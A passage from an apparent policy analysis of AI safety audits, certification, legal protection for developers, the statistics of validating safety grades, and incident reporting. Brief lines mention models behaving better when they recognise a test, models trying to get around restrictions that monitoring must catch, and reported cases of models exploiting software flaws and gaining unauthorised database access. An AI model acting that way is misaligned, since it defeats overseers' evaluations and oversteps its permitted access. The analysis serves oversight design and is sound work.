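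In July, Illinois made annual outside audits compulsory for large developers with revenue above $500 million. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and describes any material departures. The lead auditor must sign the report. The public gets a summary but no grade, so companies have no higher tier to aim for.

Congress has moved more slowly. The Great American AI Act, a draft two House members released in June, would make large developers hire federally licensed verifiers twice a year. It would also override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July its sponsors turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That bill includes independent audits and incident reports, and a developer's duties depend on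 its size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Fathom (2026) called it the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The proposals differ most clearly in what a good audit does for a company in court.

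| Proposal | Is an audit compulsory? | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|
| Fathom's original model | No | Some, for certified companies |
| SB 813, early version | No | A presumption that could protect developers of certified models |
| SB 813, as signed | No | None guaranteed, but a court can take the audit into account |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint, June 2026 | Yes, every year | No blanket protection |
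| ARI's blueprint | Yes | None |

### Does legal protection encourage point-chasing?

Legal protection makes a certificate more valuable, and whether that helps depends on what a company has to do to get one. The invented rating from earlier shows both possibilities.

Gold's strictest rule requires at least one credit in every domain. Meeting it costs 18.5 units and removes at least 30 units of risk. If Gold brings in 13 units of extra sales, a developer that cares only about money won't try for it. If legal protection is worth another 7, Gold is worth 20 and the developer does the work. This is the best case for Fathom's model. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that certification would create "a system of less risk than the industry standard".

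Under the original rules, Gold costs only 2 units, so developers already want it and the extra 7 adds no safety. It could even do harm. Suppose a developer was going to spend 12 units on securing its weights, because a theft would otherwise cost it 15 in expected damages. Once Gold protects it from those damages, the developer loses its main reason to secure the weights, which is the most useful measure on the rating's list. It can sign the pledges, publish two documents and leave the weights unsecured.

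A more valuable certificate also gives companies more reason to look for a lenient auditor and to lobby for a weaker standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". ARI rejects any legal protection for developers. It would allow auditors some protection at first, to get the profession started, but only while government examiners were checking the same risks.

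California's compromise reduces both the benefit and the danger of certification. A court can examine what the auditor checked, so a certificate from a superficial audit should count for little. But companies can't be sure how much a certificate from a thorough audit will count, and since the scheme is voluntary, few may apply.

It would be safest to test whether a certificate tracks risk before attaching any legal protection to it. That test is fairly easy for some harms and practically impossible for others.

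### Ten million conversations can settle it

Suppose one chatbot gives seriously harmful advice once in every 100,000 conversations and another does so twice as often. In 10 million conversations with each, researchers would expect 100 cases from the first and 200 from the second. Two equally safe chatbots would almost never differ that much by chance. With 1 million conversations each, researchers would expect 10 cases and 20, and equally safe chatbots would differ that much about 7% of the time. With 100,000 each, they would expect one case and two, which is too few to show which chatbot is safer.

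Popular chatbots have enough conversations for such a test, but someone has to find the harmful ones. If an automatic screen wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, it would add about 1,000 false alarms to each total, making the comparison 1,100 against 1,200. People would then have to read the flagged conversations to recover most of the difference.

The comparison also depends on who looks for the cases. If the maker of the worse chatbot found only half of its 200 cases, the two products would appear equally safe. Crash researchers rarely have this problem, because the police record fatal crashes independently of the carmaker. Researchers would also need to account for differences in users, since a chatbot popular with teenagers will get different requests from one used mainly to write code.

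Comparing one pair of chatbots can't validate a rating, because the higher-graded one would be safer half the time even if grades meant nothing. The chance of it being safer in all of five separate pairs by luck is about 3%. A real study would need more products than that, in every tier, and researchers would have to record the grades before counting the harm.

### Nine years without a catastrophe prove very little

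The July AI Safety Index graded nine companies. If none of them causes a catastrophe in the following year, that makes nine company-years without one. Suppose every company had the same annual risk *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no catastrophe would be (1 − *p*)⁹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 28%. The clean record would therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 28%. It would still be compatible with all nine companies having a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, which would be an appalling danger.

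| Annual risk to rule out | Company-years needed without a catastrophe | Time needed with nine companies |
|---|---|---|
| Above 28% | 9 | 1 year |
| Above 10% | 29 | About 3 years |
| Above 1% | 299 | About 33 years |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | About 333 years |

Even these figures make the method look better than it is. They describe the average company, and it would take even longer to find out whether a company with a B is safer than one with a D. They also hold only if the risk stays the same, but the companies will replace their models many times within the first decade. A grade could be proved wrong quickly only if the disaster it was meant to prevent happened.

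### Count the failures that come before a disaster

A grade for rare harms has to rest on evidence other than the harms themselves, such as near misses. Suppose a thief can steal a company's weights only if three safeguards fail, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, a theft succeeds once in a million attempts. An auditor can never measure that rate directly, but can count how often each safeguard fails.

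But the failures may not be independent. One stolen administrator's password might defeat all three safeguards. If a tenth of the first safeguard's failures also defeat the other two, a theft succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, a thousand times more often than if the failures were independent. Investigators therefore need to know why a safeguard failed as well as how often it fails.

Auditors can also stage attacks themselves. If a safeguard stops all 300 staged attacks, the auditor can rule out a failure rate above 1% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a 1% annual risk of catastrophe would take about 300 company-years without one, but a team could run 300 attacks in weeks. The result applies only to attacks like the staged ones. A real thief may be more inventive, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party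 AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

A company needs an explicit argument, which engineers call a safety case, to judge the risk of a disaster from such tests. The safety case sets out each step of the company's reasoning for believing a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. At level 2, auditors would verify most or all of it. A safety case makes a grade easier to challenge because a critic can dispute one assumption, such as the independence of the three safeguards, instead of arguing about the letter grade.

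A polished argument can still be wrong, so a rater could ask for predictions that could be proved wrong within a year. For instance, a company might predict that its monitoring will catch at least 95% of staged attempts by a model to get around its restrictions. If outside testers then found that it caught 60%, the grade should fall, even if nobody had been hurt.

### What incident reports lack in 2026

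Governments have begun to collect the records needed for validation. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report certain incidents, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks, and notes that some once-hypothetical dangers are now documented, such as models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and decide how to sort through it.

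Deciding which incidents to count is hard. Khan compares the phrase "critical safety incident", from OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, with a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after that law passed, a reportable incident still had no settled definition. If companies use different definitions, the company with the broadest definition will look the most dangerous.

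Incident counts also mean little without usage figures. A company with 20 incidents in 10 billion conversations has 2 per billion, while one with 5 incidents in 100 million has 50 per billion. Ranking them by incident count alone would make the first company look worse, even though its rate is lower. Researchers would also need to know which version of a system was involved and what grade it had at the time. Reports limited to serious incidents would leave out most near misses.

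The remaining weakness is that the rated companies do much of the reporting. Separate hospital records exposed the falls that nursing homes had left out of their reports. For AI, the equivalent might be fraud reports to banks, complaints from users, or logs kept by businesses whose computers a model broke into. Someone would have to link those records to a particular AI system, which the victims often can't identify.

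A rater could require a company's incident log and usage figures for every tier, even before the law requires them. It shouldn't deduct points for the number of incidents logged, at least at first, because the companies that looked hardest for incidents would lose the most points. It could instead have auditors search a random sample of conversations for incidents and compare their findings with the log.
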